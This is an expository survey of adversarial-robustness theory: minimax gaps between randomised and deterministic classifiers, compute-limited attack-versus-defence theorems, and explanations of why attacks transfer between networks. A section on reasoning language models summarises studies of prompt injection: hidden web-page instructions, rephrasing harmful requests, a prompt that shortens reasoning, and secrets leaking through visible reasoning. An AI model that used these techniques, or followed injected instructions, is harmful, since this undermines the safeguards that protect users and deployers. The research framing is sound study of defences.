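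For a randomised classifier, let $q_i$ be the lowest probability of a correct label that the attacker can force on input $i$. The label probabilities at any one place add up to 1, so the same limits apply, but $q_i$ can now be any number between 0 and 1. This is the fractional set-packing problem. In the triangle, the best whole-number solution protects one input, for a weighted total of 1/3, while the best fractional solution sets every $q_i$ to 1/2, for a weighted total of 1/2.

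The fractional problem is a linear program, and every linear program with an optimal solution has a dual with the same optimal value. Here, as Dai and colleagues show, the dual describes a transferable attack:

1. The attacker gives each conflict $e$ a weight $z_e$, counting a single input as a conflict with itself. The weights of the conflicts that contain input $i$ must add up to at least $p_i$.
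2. It sends at most $z_e$ of each member's probability to the common place of $e$.
3. A classifier can be right about at most $z_e$ of the data there, so its accuracy is at most the sum of the weights, which the attacker makes as small as possible.

The two optimal values are equal, so this attack guarantees a risk equal to the lowest adversarial risk that a randomised classifier can achieve. That lowest risk is therefore the sup-inf value, as expected from the minimax theorem for mixtures. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim prove the same equality for continuous data under technical conditions.

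*Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) studies the randomisation gap, which is how much the best randomised classifier improves on the best deterministic one. If the deterministic defender may use any classifier, this gap equals the difference between the inf-sup and sup-inf values.

### Why two classes never produce a gap

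A gap can also appear without a triangle. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues place five equally likely inputs of different classes in a ring, so that each conflicts only with its two neighbours. Protecting one input rules out protecting either neighbour, so a deterministic classifier can protect at most two of the five, and its adversarial risk is at least 3/5. A randomised classifier can label every input correctly with probability 1/2, even under attack. An attacker who moves each input to a point it shares with a randomly chosen neighbour guarantees an error rate of 1/2, so the gap is 1/10.

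In a ring of six, a deterministic classifier can protect every other input, which is half of them, and there is no gap. With only two classes, every conflict joins a plus input to a minus input, so the classes alternate around any ring and the number of inputs is even. Graph theorists call such a graph bipartite. (Three classes are enough for a ring of five, for example in the order a, b, a, b, c.)

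The threshold argument that turned a mixture into a vote also shows that the whole-number and fractional problems have the same optimal value in any bipartite graph. Given a fractional solution, we draw a random threshold $t$ and protect the plus inputs with $q_i > t$ and the minus inputs with $q_j > 1 - t$. Two conflicting inputs are never both protected, because $q_i + q_j$ would then exceed 1, and the selection has the same expected value as the fractional solution. The argument fails for the triangle because no way of drawing three thresholds selects each input with probability 1/2 without sometimes selecting two at once.

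### Which arrangements allow a gap

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues identify the arrangements of labelled inputs that can produce a gap. For a given set of inputs, some choice of probabilities gives a positive gap exactly when at least one of these conditions holds:

- Some group of inputs conflicts in every pair, but the attacker cannot bring the whole group to one place. The triangle at a budget of 0.55 is an example.
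- The graph of pairwise conflicts contains an odd ring of five or more inputs with no other conflicts among them, or the reverse pattern, in which the pairs that do *not* conflict form such a ring.

The conditions concern only positions and labels, but whether there is a gap for particular data also depends on the probabilities. In the triangle, the gap disappears once one class makes up half of the data. A computer can check the two conditions efficiently, but deciding whether the gap reaches a given size is co-NP-complete, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

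The first condition never holds if the budget limits the largest change to any single pixel. The attacker can then reach any point in a box with sides parallel to the axes. If every two boxes in a group overlap, so do their ranges along each axis, which means some value on each axis lies in all the ranges. Combining these values gives a point in every box. Odd rings can still occur, so a gap is still possible with this kind of budget.

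### How large the gap can be

The gap can approach 1/2 as the number of classes grows. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues take $K$ equally likely inputs, each from a different class and each at distance 1 from the origin along its own axis. An attacker who can move each input a straight-line distance of up to $1/\sqrt{2}$ can bring any two to the same point, but not any three. A deterministic classifier can protect at most one input, so its risk is at least $1 - 1/K$, while a randomised classifier can achieve 1/2. With ten classes, these risks are 0.9 and 0.5.

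The second construction also works for the pixel-by-pixel budget and needs far fewer classes than inputs. It starts from a conflict graph without triangles, such as the ring of five, and repeatedly replaces the graph with six linked copies of itself. Each step multiplies the number of inputs by six, but the number a deterministic classifier can protect grows at most fourfold. A randomised classifier can still protect every input with probability 1/2. After five steps, there are 38,880 inputs, a deterministic classifier can protect at most about 5% of them, and the gap is at least 0.44. Any graph can be the conflict graph of some data set if the inputs have enough dimensions, but nothing suggests that natural data look like this.

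A short argument shows that the gap can't exceed 1/2, and that it is small whenever the sup-inf value is small. Suppose a randomised classifier has adversarial risk $r$, and replace it with a deterministic one that always gives the most probable label. If the attacker can't push the randomised classifier's chance of error on an input up to 1/2, the correct label has a probability above 1/2 everywhere within reach, so the deterministic classifier is always right about that input. The remaining inputs make up at most $2r$ of the data, since otherwise the average error would exceed $r$. Taking the best randomised classifier gives

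$$\text{inf-sup value} \le 2 \times \text{sup-inf value}.$$

The gap is therefore at most the sup-inf value $r$. It is also at most $1 - r$, because no risk exceeds 1. Since $r$ and $1 - r$ cannot both exceed 1/2, the gap is at most 1/2.

### Image data and trained networks

Dai and colleagues computed the lowest risk of any randomised classifier, which is also the sup-inf value, on real images. For the handwritten digits 1, 4 and 7 from MNIST, with straight-line distance, they found:

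| Budget | 1,000 training images per class | All training images of these digits |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| 2.5 | 0.019 | 0.026 |
| 3.0 | 0.088 | 0.110 |
| 3.5 | 0.228 | 0.259 |

The inequality above implies that the gap on each set of images is at most the number in the table. At a budget of 2, a tailored attack on the best deterministic classifier therefore gains at most half a percentage point over the best transferable attack.

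For all ten classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10, listing every conflict would take too long, so Dai and colleagues computed bounds instead. Leaving out the larger conflicts relaxes the constraints on the classifier, which gives a lower bound on the randomised risk. To get an upper bound on the deterministic risk, they put the images in a random order, favouring those with a high $q_i$ in the pairs-only solution, and kept each image that came before everything it conflicted with. No two of the kept images conflict, so a deterministic classifier can protect them all. At small budgets the two bounds are almost equal, so any gap must be small. The upper bound becomes loose at budgets of about 3 on MNIST and 4.5 on CIFAR-10, and beyond that the size of the gap is uncertain.

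Conflicts among three or more images matter little in these data. At a budget of 3, the CIFAR-10 training set has about 3 million conflicts of three images and 10 million of four, yet including them did not change the computed bound. García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024) found the same on smaller samples in *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*. With four classes of 50 images each, using only conflicts between pairs gave almost exactly the same result as including larger ones until the risk reached about 0.3. Above that, larger conflicts began to matter, especially when the budget limited the change to each pixel.

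These numbers all describe finite samples, and the table shows that they rise with sample size. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) proves that the best classifiers and attacks for a sample converge to those for the underlying distribution as the sample grows, but this doesn't show that a few thousand images per class are enough for a close approximation. The gap for the full distribution could therefore be larger than the gap in the sample.

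Trained networks are much further from the optimum than the multiclass gap could explain. Dai and colleagues trained a large network on planes, birds and ships from CIFAR-10 with TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training. Its error rate under attack was about 0.6, compared with 0.67 for guessing, at a budget where the best possible classifier has a risk near zero. Larger networks helped only at the smallest budget tested. The cause could be the limits of the architecture or a failure of training, and the experiments do not distinguish between them. Either way, the defender in the finite examples can use any classifier, so we can infer little from them about the gap for a class of networks that falls so far short of the optimum.

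Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that a network gives to the correct class. García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, show that the lowest achievable cross-entropy under attack solves a problem with the same packing limits, but with $\log q_i$ in place of $q_i$. In the triangle, a network that outputs 1/2 for each of the two classes at every meeting place has a loss of $\log 2$ on every input, and the coin-tossing attack guarantees the same loss against any network, so the gap in the loss is zero. But if the network reports only its most probable class, it is a deterministic classifier again, and a tailored attack can make it wrong on at least two of the three inputs. Drawing the label at random according to the output probabilities would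 keep the error rate at 1/2.

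## Does more computing power produce one attack that beats every classifier?

So far, both players have had unlimited computing power. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2026) limit both players' computing power and ask when having an attack on each model guarantees a single attack that works on all of them. They prove that this guarantee holds for classification if the attacker has roughly the square of the defenders' computing power. For tasks where an input can have many correct answers, such as translation, the guarantee can fail if the attacker has slightly less than that.

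### Who sends what to whom

This game has no perturbation budget, so the attacker may send any input, but it has to look natural. The defender therefore returns an answer and a flag that marks the input as suspicious or not. Both players are circuits and can draw labelled examples of the task. A circuit's size is its number of logic gates, which is roughly the running time of the program it carries out.

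| | Before the attack | The attack | The reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transferable attack | Nothing | The attacker sends an input without seeing any model | The defender computes an answer and a flag |
| Adversarial defence | The defender publishes a model and a flagging rule, but keeps some random bits private | The attacker studies both and sends an input | The published model gives the answer and the rule gives the flag |
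| Active defence | The same | The same | The defender uses extra resources to compute a new answer, and the rule gives the flag |

A transferable attack succeeds if every defender up to a given size often misclassifies its inputs and flags them about as often as natural inputs. Either condition is easy to meet alone. The attacker could meet the first by sending bizarre inputs that no small circuit can label, and the second by forwarding natural ones.

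An adversarial defence must have a low error rate on natural inputs. It must also ensure that, for every attacker up to a given size, either the model answers most of the attacker's inputs correctly or the rule flags those inputs at a noticeably different rate from natural ones.

A task without a transferable attack does not necessarily have an adversarial defence. For each attack there is a defender that can withstand it, but different attacks may require different defenders, whereas an adversarial defence is a single defender that withstands every attack. This is the same difference as between the sup-inf and inf-sup problems, but with limits on computation.

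### Either an attack or a defence

Let $S$ be the computing budget of the player who moves first, and suppose that a circuit of size about $\sqrt{S}$ can learn the task. (Here and below, "about" hides logarithmic factors.) Gluch and colleagues prove that at least one of these exists:

- a transferable attack of size about $S$ that beats every defender of size up to about $\sqrt{S}$
- an adversarial defence of size about $S$ that resists every attacker of size up to about $\sqrt{S}$.

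Moving first was a disadvantage in the earlier games, but here the player who moves first has much more computing power. The proof shows what that player can do with it.

Let $m$, about $\sqrt{S}$, be the size limit for the smaller circuits. Each row of a table is an attack circuit of size at most $m$, and each column is a defending circuit of size at most $m$. The entry, which the defender wants to be high, is essentially

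$$\frac{\Pr[\text{correct answer}]}{1-c} + \frac{\text{difference in flag rates}}{d},$$

where $c$ is the error rate that a transferable attack should cause and $d$ is the largest difference in flag rates that it may cause.

The table is finite, so von Neumann's theorem gives the game a single value if both players may mix. But an optimal mixture might use an astronomical number of circuits, and a machine that contained them all would be far too large. A 1994 theorem by Richard Lipton and Neal Young shows that a much smaller mixture does nearly as well. It consists of $k$ circuits drawn at random from the optimal mixture, each used with equal probability. Against any one opponent, the chance that the smaller mixture does noticeably worse shrinks exponentially with $k$. If $k$ is proportional to the logarithm of the number of opponents, some draw therefore works against all of them at once.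 There are roughly $2^{m \log m}$ circuits of size $m$, so $k$ is about $m$. A machine that stores $k$ circuits of size $m$ has size about $m^2$, or $S$, which accounts for the quadratic advantage.

If the value of the game is below 1, the attacker's mixture keeps the sum below 1 against every small defender. Each of the two terms is then below 1 as well. Every small defender therefore has an error rate above $c$ and flag rates that differ by less than $d$, which makes the mixture a transferable attack. (Attacks on an ensemble of surrogate models are its practical counterpart.)

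If the value is at least 1, the defender has a mixture $B$ that does well against every small attack. An adversarial defence must also publish a model for the attacker to study, so the defender publishes an ordinary trained classifier $f$ and keeps the random choices of $B$ private. The defender also tosses a private coin. On heads, it flags an input if $B$ flags it, and on tails, it flags an input if $B$ and $f$ give different labels.

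1. Seeing $f$ gives the attacker no real advantage, because the attacks in the table can already include a learner that trains such a classifier.
2. $B$ labels natural inputs mostly correctly. One possible attack is to send a natural input, and the flag rates are then identical, so $B$ can score well only through correct labels.
3. Against any small attack, $B$ either flags the inputs at an unusual rate or labels them mostly correctly. In the first case, the defender detects the attack when the coin shows heads.
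4. In the second case, if $f$ is often wrong, it often disagrees with $B$. On natural inputs, both are mostly right and so mostly agree. The defender therefore detects the attack when the coin shows tails, unless $f$ answers it mostly correctly.

The last step works only if each input has a single correct label, so that a disagreement means at least one answer is wrong. Two different translations of a sentence can both be correct, and the defender, who sees only examples, has no general way to check whether an answer is valid.

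### How strong the guarantees are

The result grew out of a theorem in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) that every learning task has a transferable attack, an adversarial defence or a watermark. A watermark is a weakness that a model's owner builds into it to prove ownership. The owner prepares natural-looking inputs that anyone who merely copied the model gets wrong, but that someone with the resources to train a new model from scratch can answer correctly.

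Gluch and colleagues later observed that a watermark also yields a transferable attack, since smaller defenders get the same inputs wrong even when they have the model. The three-way theorem therefore already implies a choice between attack and defence, but with weaker guarantees. They compare the two results for two error rates that the attack might cause:

| Theorem | Attack: error rate at least | Attack: flag rates differ by less than | Defence: error rate below | Or flag rates differ by at least |
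|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.0005 |
| 2026 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.001 |
| 2024 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.000005 |
| 2026 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.00005 |

The new attack guarantee is far better, but the defence is still weak. With two classes, a coin toss has an error rate of 0.5, so a bound of 0.54 is of little use. The bound of 0.25 is more useful, but the alternative in the same row is a difference in flag rates of 0.00005, or one extra flag per 20,000 inputs. The definition also doesn't limit how often the rule flags natural inputs.

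Gluch and colleagues consider both sides of the dichotomy good news, because a defender can either use the defence or stop looking for one. I am more cautious because the proof shows that suitable circuits exist without giving a practical way to find them, and a defence that barely detects an attack may not be worth deploying. Also, one of the two alternatives holds for each input length, but it may not be the same one for every length.

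### A task with a transferable attack

Public-key encryption provides a task where one attack beats every efficient classifier. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the secret key can decrypt it. A natural input consists of a public key, a random bit and an encryption of that bit. The correct label is the encrypted bit. The task is trivial to learn, because a classifier can copy the unencrypted bit.

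The attacker encrypts one random bit and shows another, independent random bit in the open. The visible bit gives no information about the label, so an efficient defender can do no better than guess and is wrong about half the time. The defender also can't tell whether the two bits differ without breaking the encryption. If the attacker always showed the wrong bit, a defender could beat the attack by answering the opposite, so the visible bit has to be random.

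In this attack, an attacker of one fixed polynomial size beats defenders of every polynomial size, so the attacker does not need a quadratic advantage. But a defender with unlimited computing power could decrypt the bit and answer correctly, so the attack works only against defenders with limited computing power.

Gluch and colleagues can add the same weakness to any two-class task. They attach an encryption of 0 to every natural input and define the new label as the old one, flipped if the encrypted bit is 1. Natural inputs keep their labels, but an attacker can make the label unpredictable by attaching an encryption of a random bit instead. Both constructions are artificial because the correct label depends on something that no person could see either. They show that transferable attacks in this sense can exist, but not that one exists for ordinary image classification.

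The 2024 paper used a stronger cryptographic assumption, fully homomorphic encryption, which allows anyone to compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. In the same paper, Głuch and colleagues showed that any task with a transferable attack must be hard enough to yield a cryptographic primitive. They also showed that defences exist for simple tasks, meaning those with bounded VC dimension, which limits how many patterns of labels a class of classifiers can produce.

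Learning a threshold is an example of a simple task. The inputs are whole numbers, and the label is 1 if the number is at least some unknown $k$ and 0 otherwise. The defender flags every number between the largest training example with label 0 and the smallest with label 1. Its classifier can make errors only in that interval, so the defender flags every input the classifier gets wrong, however powerful the attacker is. With enough training examples, few natural inputs fall in the interval.

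### Answering after the attack

Gluch and colleagues construct a task to show that the dichotomy can fail when inputs have many correct answers. The task uses a long computation whose steps must be done one after another, so extra processors hardly help. An input of level $\ell$ contains the state of the computation after $\ell$ steps and a short proof that the state is right. A correct answer is any state at least $\sqrt{\ell}$ steps further on, again with a proof.

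Half of the natural inputs have level 1, a quarter have level 2, and so on, so a model can answer almost all of them from a few stored states. Half of the inputs at every level are encrypted, which hides their level. The encryption is fully homomorphic, so a model can still compute an encrypted answer.

Any fixed model that is cheap enough to run has a weakness. Suppose that training it took $S$ steps.

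1. The attacker gives the model an input, uses the answer as the next input, and repeats this.
2. Each correct answer raises the level by at least $\sqrt{\ell}$. After roughly $\sqrt{S}$ rounds, the level would be higher than training and the attack together could have computed, so the model must fail at some point before that.
3. The attacker encrypts the input on which the model failed and sends it half the time. Otherwise, it sends a natural unencrypted input, so that the mix looks normal.

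The model then errs on at least about a quarter of the attacker's inputs, and no efficient rule can distinguish them from natural ones. (A model might perform better on encrypted inputs than on open ones, so the attacker tests it on encrypted copies for which it holds the keys.)

An active defender waits for the input, then continues the computation from the state the input contains. An attacker with a budget proportional to $S$ cannot reach a level far above $S$, so slightly more than $\sqrt{S}$ extra steps are always enough. The defender doesn't need to detect the attack or even use its trained model.

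The same procedure rules out a transferable attack, because it is a small defender that answers every such attack correctly. The task therefore has neither a transferable attack nor an adversarial defence. Every fixed model that uses little compute has an attack that beats it, but no single attack beats every defender. The compute budgets in this result fall just short of the quadratic advantage in the classification theorem.

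In this task, the active procedure's benefit comes from using more computation on each input than the published model is allowed to use. If a published model could take more than about $\sqrt{S}$ steps per input, the defender could publish the active procedure as its model.

A second task avoids that restriction by limiting training examples instead of time. The level now counts digital signatures, which the players can obtain only from examples, and a correct answer to an input of level $\ell$ must prove knowledge of at least $\sqrt{\ell}$ more signatures. An active defender with $K$ training examples can draw roughly $\sqrt{K}$ new examples after seeing the input, which is enough to answer any efficient attacker with at most $K/4$ examples. Every fixed model of polynomial size trained on $K$ examples fails against some attacker with only slightly more than $\sqrt{K}$ examples. A longer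 running time does not help the fixed model, because it lacks the signatures it needs.

Neither construction works for classification. If each input has one correct label, a defender can publish an ordinary model and flag any input that the active procedure labels differently. This turns an active defence into an adversarial defence of about the same total size.

Gluch and colleagues do not know whether every learnable task with many correct answers has an attack or a defence once the advantage is quadratic, or at least some larger polynomial. They also do not know whether some classification task has neither when the advantage is less than quadratic. It is also unknown whether some tasks require an active defender to build on its trained model, as a language model does when it reasons for longer.

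### Longer reasoning in language models

Gluch and colleagues present their theorem as formal evidence for an effect that Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues measured in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). Zaremba's team tested OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and varied how much computation the models spent on these steps. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked passage, where the attacker tried to make it answer 42. In another, the attacker hid instructions in a web page. In both, the attacks' success rate generally fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer, without any training against these attacks.

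One experiment compared tailored and transferred attacks. Forty testers attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced, until they had 20 successful prompts for each level. They then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

| Reasoning level | Success rate of prompts from other levels | Average attempts per successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
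| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

More reasoning about doubled the resources needed for tailored attacks and about halved the success rate of transferred attacks, but it didn't stop either kind. With only 80 transferred prompts per reasoning level, the differences between the top three levels mean little.

The benefit of longer reasoning largely disappeared when the rules were ambiguous. Attackers who wanted harmful information could often rephrase a request until answering it no longer clearly broke the rules, and longer reasoning did not prevent this. Zaremba and colleagues also found a prompt that made the model think less, which left o1-mini in particular more vulnerable. The theorem does not cover this attack because its defender always completes the extra steps.

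Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found similar gains in open models in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*. When they raised the reasoning limit of QwQ-32B from 100 to 16,000 tokens (short pieces of text), the share of injected instructions it ignored rose from about 35% to 75%. Refusals of harmful requests barely changed in the models they tested.

Judging the written reasoning instead of the final answer reversed the result. For R1-Qwen-14B, the share of cases where the reasoning stayed free of the injected instruction fell from about 90% to below 20%, because a longer text has more places where the instruction can appear. How much this matters depends on the attacker's goal. A secret leaks as soon as it appears in visible reasoning, but an attacker who wants to change the final answer may gain nothing.

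Training also matters more in these experiments than in the theorem. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most when the model is already fairly robust and the attacked inputs resemble its training data. In the constructed tasks, by contrast, the active defender computes its answer without the published model. Even with reasoning, models are not fully robust. Li, Krishnan and Padman (*Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, 2026) pressured nine frontier reasoning models over several turns of conversation. Most did significantly better than models without such reasoning, but misleading suggestions worked against all nine.

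### Image defences that compute at test time

Extra computation after the input arrives has done little to make image classifiers more robust. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-examined nine defences that either clean up each image or adjust the network before classifying it. None was significantly more robust than the best fixed networks, and they made classification 2 to 518 times slower.

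The slowest of the nine defences had a reported accuracy of 51.0% under attack on CIFAR-10, but only 3.7% when Croce and colleagues tailored the attack to it. Another fell from 69.7% to 33.7%. This was still an improvement on the undefended network inside it, which had an accuracy of zero, but many adversarially trained networks do better without the extra computation. Four of the nine made an already robust network worse, by 1 to 5.5 percentage points.

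The theorem is only that extra computation helps on some task, so these failures do not contradict it. In the constructed tasks, the extra computation produces an answer with a proof that it is correct. The image defences produced no such proof. One altered each image to raise the network's confidence in the label it had already predicted, which almost never changes the label. Its reported accuracy was 79.2%, but under an attack that used only the predicted labels, accuracy was 66.6% both with and without the defence.

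## Why do attacks made for one classifier fool others?

An attack tailored to one network often fools another, even though it isn't designed to. The minimax theorem of Frank and Niles-Weed explains this only for networks close to the best possible robustness, and ordinary networks are far less robust. Other explanations start from something ordinary networks may have in common, such as their predictions, decision boundaries or the patterns they learn from the data.

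### Models that agree on most inputs

Two accurate classifiers give most inputs the same label. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, proved that, under some assumptions about the data, two classifiers that agree this often must share some vulnerable points.

They assume that a generator $g$ produces the images by turning a list $z$ of independent standard normal numbers into a picture. The generator has to be smooth, so that two lists at distance $t$ give images at most $\omega(t)$ apart. Let $f$ and $h$ be two classifiers that disagree on at most a share $\delta$ of the images, and suppose that $f$ gives no label to more than $1/2 - \delta$ of them. By Theorem 3, a single change of length at most $\eta$ alters the labels of both classifiers on at least this share of images:

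$$1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\; e^{-\omega^{-1}(\eta)^2/2} - 2\delta.$$

For one classifier, the same bound holds without the last term, so requiring the attack to fool both lowers the bound by $2\delta$. If each classifier has an error rate of 1%, they disagree on at most 2% of images, and the bound drops by 4 percentage points. For a generator with $\omega(t) = Lt$, a change of length $2L$ then alters one classifier's label on at least 83% of images and both labels on at least 79%.

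The proof uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which implies that if a region contains half the probability of a normal distribution, most of the other half lies close to that region.

1. For each label $i$, consider the lists $z$ for which neither classifier answers $i$. By assumption, this region has at least half the probability.
2. Most of the remaining lists are therefore a short distance from it.
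3. If both classifiers answer $i$ at such a list, moving into the region changes both labels, and the smoothness of $g$ keeps the change to the image small.
4. Lists on which the classifiers already disagree don't count. Each of them turns up under two labels, which gives the term $2\delta$.

The theorem guarantees that a shared change exists, but an attack tailored to $f$ may find a different one. The changes the theorem covers are also very large. For CIFAR-10, Fawzi and colleagues calculated that a change with a tenth of the image's norm is enough to fool any classifier on a quarter of images. For the two ordinary networks they tested, changes more than 400 times smaller fooled the network on the same share of images. The proof also moves each image to another image that the generator can produce, whose true class may be different, so both classifiers' new answers may be correct.

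### Boundaries that lie close together

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) directly measured how much the weaknesses of two models overlap. For each handwritten digit, it looked for as many mutually perpendicular directions as possible in which a change of length 5 fooled a small network. Many such directions can exist because an attack need not follow the gradient exactly. If moving a distance of 1 along the gradient is enough to cause an error, there can be up to 25 perpendicular directions in which a step of length 5 moves that far along the gradient.

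An average of 44.28 directions per image fooled the first network, and 24.87 of them also fooled a second, deeper network. Random combinations of these directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. For a pair of convolutional networks, 15.18 directions fooled the first, and only 2.24 of them transferred to the second.

They also measured distances between decision boundaries. Starting from a test image, they moved in a straight line until a model's label changed, then did the same with another model along the same line. The difference between the two distances is the distance between the boundaries in that direction. They used three directions:

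- towards the nearest test image of another class
- along an attack tailored to the first model
- towards a random point that the first model puts in another class.

The models were a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network, trained on digits and on Android malware. For most pairs, the two decision boundaries were closer to each other than to the starting point, even in directions unrelated to an attack. An attack that goes slightly past one boundary will therefore often cross the other. Along attacks tailored to the support vector machine, however, the other models' boundaries were much further from its own.

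Adversarial training at the time did little to change this. In the direction of an attack on an undefended network, that network's boundary was 1.64 away on average, and an adversarially trained network's boundary was 0.63 from it. An attack of length 5 would easily cross both boundaries at these distances.

Attacks can still fail to transfer between two models that are both accurate and both easy to fool. Tramèr and colleagues showed this with linear and quadratic classifiers that distinguish 3s from 7s. At first, more than 60% of attacks transferred between the two. The researchers then altered two pixels at the centre of every image so that they had opposite signs in the 3s and the same sign in the 7s. A linear classifier can't use this pattern, because neither pixel is informative alone, but a quadratic classifier can multiply the two and identify the digit from the sign of the product.

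After training on these images, the linear classifier was still vulnerable to the usual gradient attack, and the quadratic one to a change that reversed the two-pixel pattern. Neither of these tailored attacks worked on the other classifier, but an attacker could fool both with a transferable attack that combined the two changes.

### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

The boundary measurements show that models resemble each other, but not why. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) traced the resemblance to the data. They argue that images contain patterns that predict the label well but can be reversed by a tiny change. People don't notice these patterns, but training a network only for accuracy doesn't favor features such as ears or tails over them. Two networks trained on similar data are likely to learn the same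 fragile patterns, so a change that reverses those patterns fools both.

For two classes with labels $y = \pm 1$, a feature is any function $F$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted change:

$$\mathbb{E}[y\,F(x)] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\text{permitted } r} y\,F(x + r)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

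The fragile features are those that meet the first condition but not the second.

To test whether such features are useful, Ilyas and colleagues picked a new class for each image in a training set, altered the image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. To a person, all of these images look mislabelled. A picture of a dog, for example, might be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled images.

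| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| New class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| New class determined by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most convincing. If every dog is labeled "cat" during training, a network that relied on the visible shape of a dog would misclassify real dogs, so the network must have learned mostly from the tiny alterations. With random classes, the alterations might also add a little visible evidence for the new class, but a follow-up by Gabriel Goh found that this accounts for only a small amount of accuracy.

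To connect the experiment to transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on a relabelled set of the last kind, made with a ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from this set, the more often attacks on the ResNet-50 fooled an ordinarily trained network of that architecture. Five architectures are few for a correlation, but a result by Preetum Nakkiran supports the same conclusion. Nakkiran constructed changes that fool one network but do not transfer to others, and found that a new network could not learn a good classifier from them. Fragile patterns are therefore not the only source of adversarial examples, though they may be the main source of those that transfer.

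*Defense That Attacks* (2025) complicates this account. It found that attacks made for adversarially trained networks worked across many architecture families, while attacks made for ordinary networks transferred less well, except between close relatives such as DenseNet121 and DenseNet201. A possible reason, based on a map of which pixels mattered to each network, is that the ordinary networks relied on local texture and fine detail, while the adversarially trained ones relied on more meaningful parts of the image. If all ordinary networks learned the same fragile patterns, attacks made for them should transfer more widely, so the fine detail a network uses may partly depend on its architecture.

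### Similar gradients and smooth models

A small change to an input raises a network's loss mainly to the extent that it follows the gradient, so two networks with similar gradients should be vulnerable to the same changes. *TRS* (2021) derives bounds on transfer from this idea. An attack aimed at a particular wrong label transfers if both networks classify the input correctly before the attack and both give that wrong label after it.

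The bounds depend on two properties. Gradient similarity $S$ is the cosine of the angle between the two networks' loss gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Smoothness depends on $\beta$, the fastest rate at which a network's gradient changes as the input moves, with a low $\beta$ for a smooth network. The lower bound on the probability of transfer has roughly the form $C - k\sqrt{1 - S_{\min}}$, where $C$ and $k$ do not depend on the similarity. The upper bound is

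$$\Pr[\text{transfer}] \le \frac{\xi_f + \xi_h}{\ell_{\min} - \varepsilon B\Big(1 + \sqrt{\tfrac{1 + S_{\max}}{2}}\Big) - \beta\varepsilon^2},$$

as long as the denominator is positive. Here $\xi_f$ and $\xi_h$ are the networks' average losses on unaltered data, $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest loss that either network has for the wrong label before the attack, and $B$ is the greatest length of a gradient.

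The square root appears because one change cannot fully follow two different gradients. If they are perpendicular, a change that follows both equally moves only 71% of its length along each. The term in brackets then falls from 2 to 1.71, a modest reduction. Smoothness matters because, if the gradient changes quickly, its direction at the original image is a poor guide to the loss a short distance away. For example, two jagged boundaries can run side by side even though the gradients are perpendicular almost everywhere.

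The experiments in *TRS* support this. An ensemble of networks trained together to have perpendicular gradients had 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under projected gradient descent with a budget of 0.01 per pixel value. Making the networks smooth as well raised accuracy to 50.5%. This comparison doesn't isolate transfer, because smoothing can also make each network more robust by itself. A more direct measurement found that attacks often transferred between networks trained with GAL, an earlier method that also penalises similar gradients but doesn't enforce smoothness, and rarely transferred between the *TRS* networks.

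Smoothness brings the two bounds closer together, so transfer depends more closely on gradient similarity. Smooth networks share many attacks if their gradients are similar and few if their gradients are perpendicular, so smoothness does not always reduce transfer.

This helps to explain a puzzle that Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) studied in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*. Attacks transfer better if the surrogate was adversarially trained with a small budget, but worse if the budget was large. As the training budget grew, the surrogate became steadily smoother and its gradients less like those of an ordinary target. The benefit of smoothness outweighs the harm from less similar gradients at small budgets, but not at large ones.

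Zhang and colleagues suspect that gradient similarity falls because adversarial examples shift the surrogate's training data away from the target's. Four other ways of modifying the training data or labels, such as blending pairs of images, also reduced both gradient similarity and transfer. If this explanation is right, the underlying cause is again the data, which affect transfer through the gradients.

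### Features that share too little space

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) notes that the relabelling experiment explains vulnerability purely in terms of the data. More recent work looks at how a network stores what it has learned. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. The features' directions then cannot all be perpendicular, so activating one feature partly activates or suppresses others.

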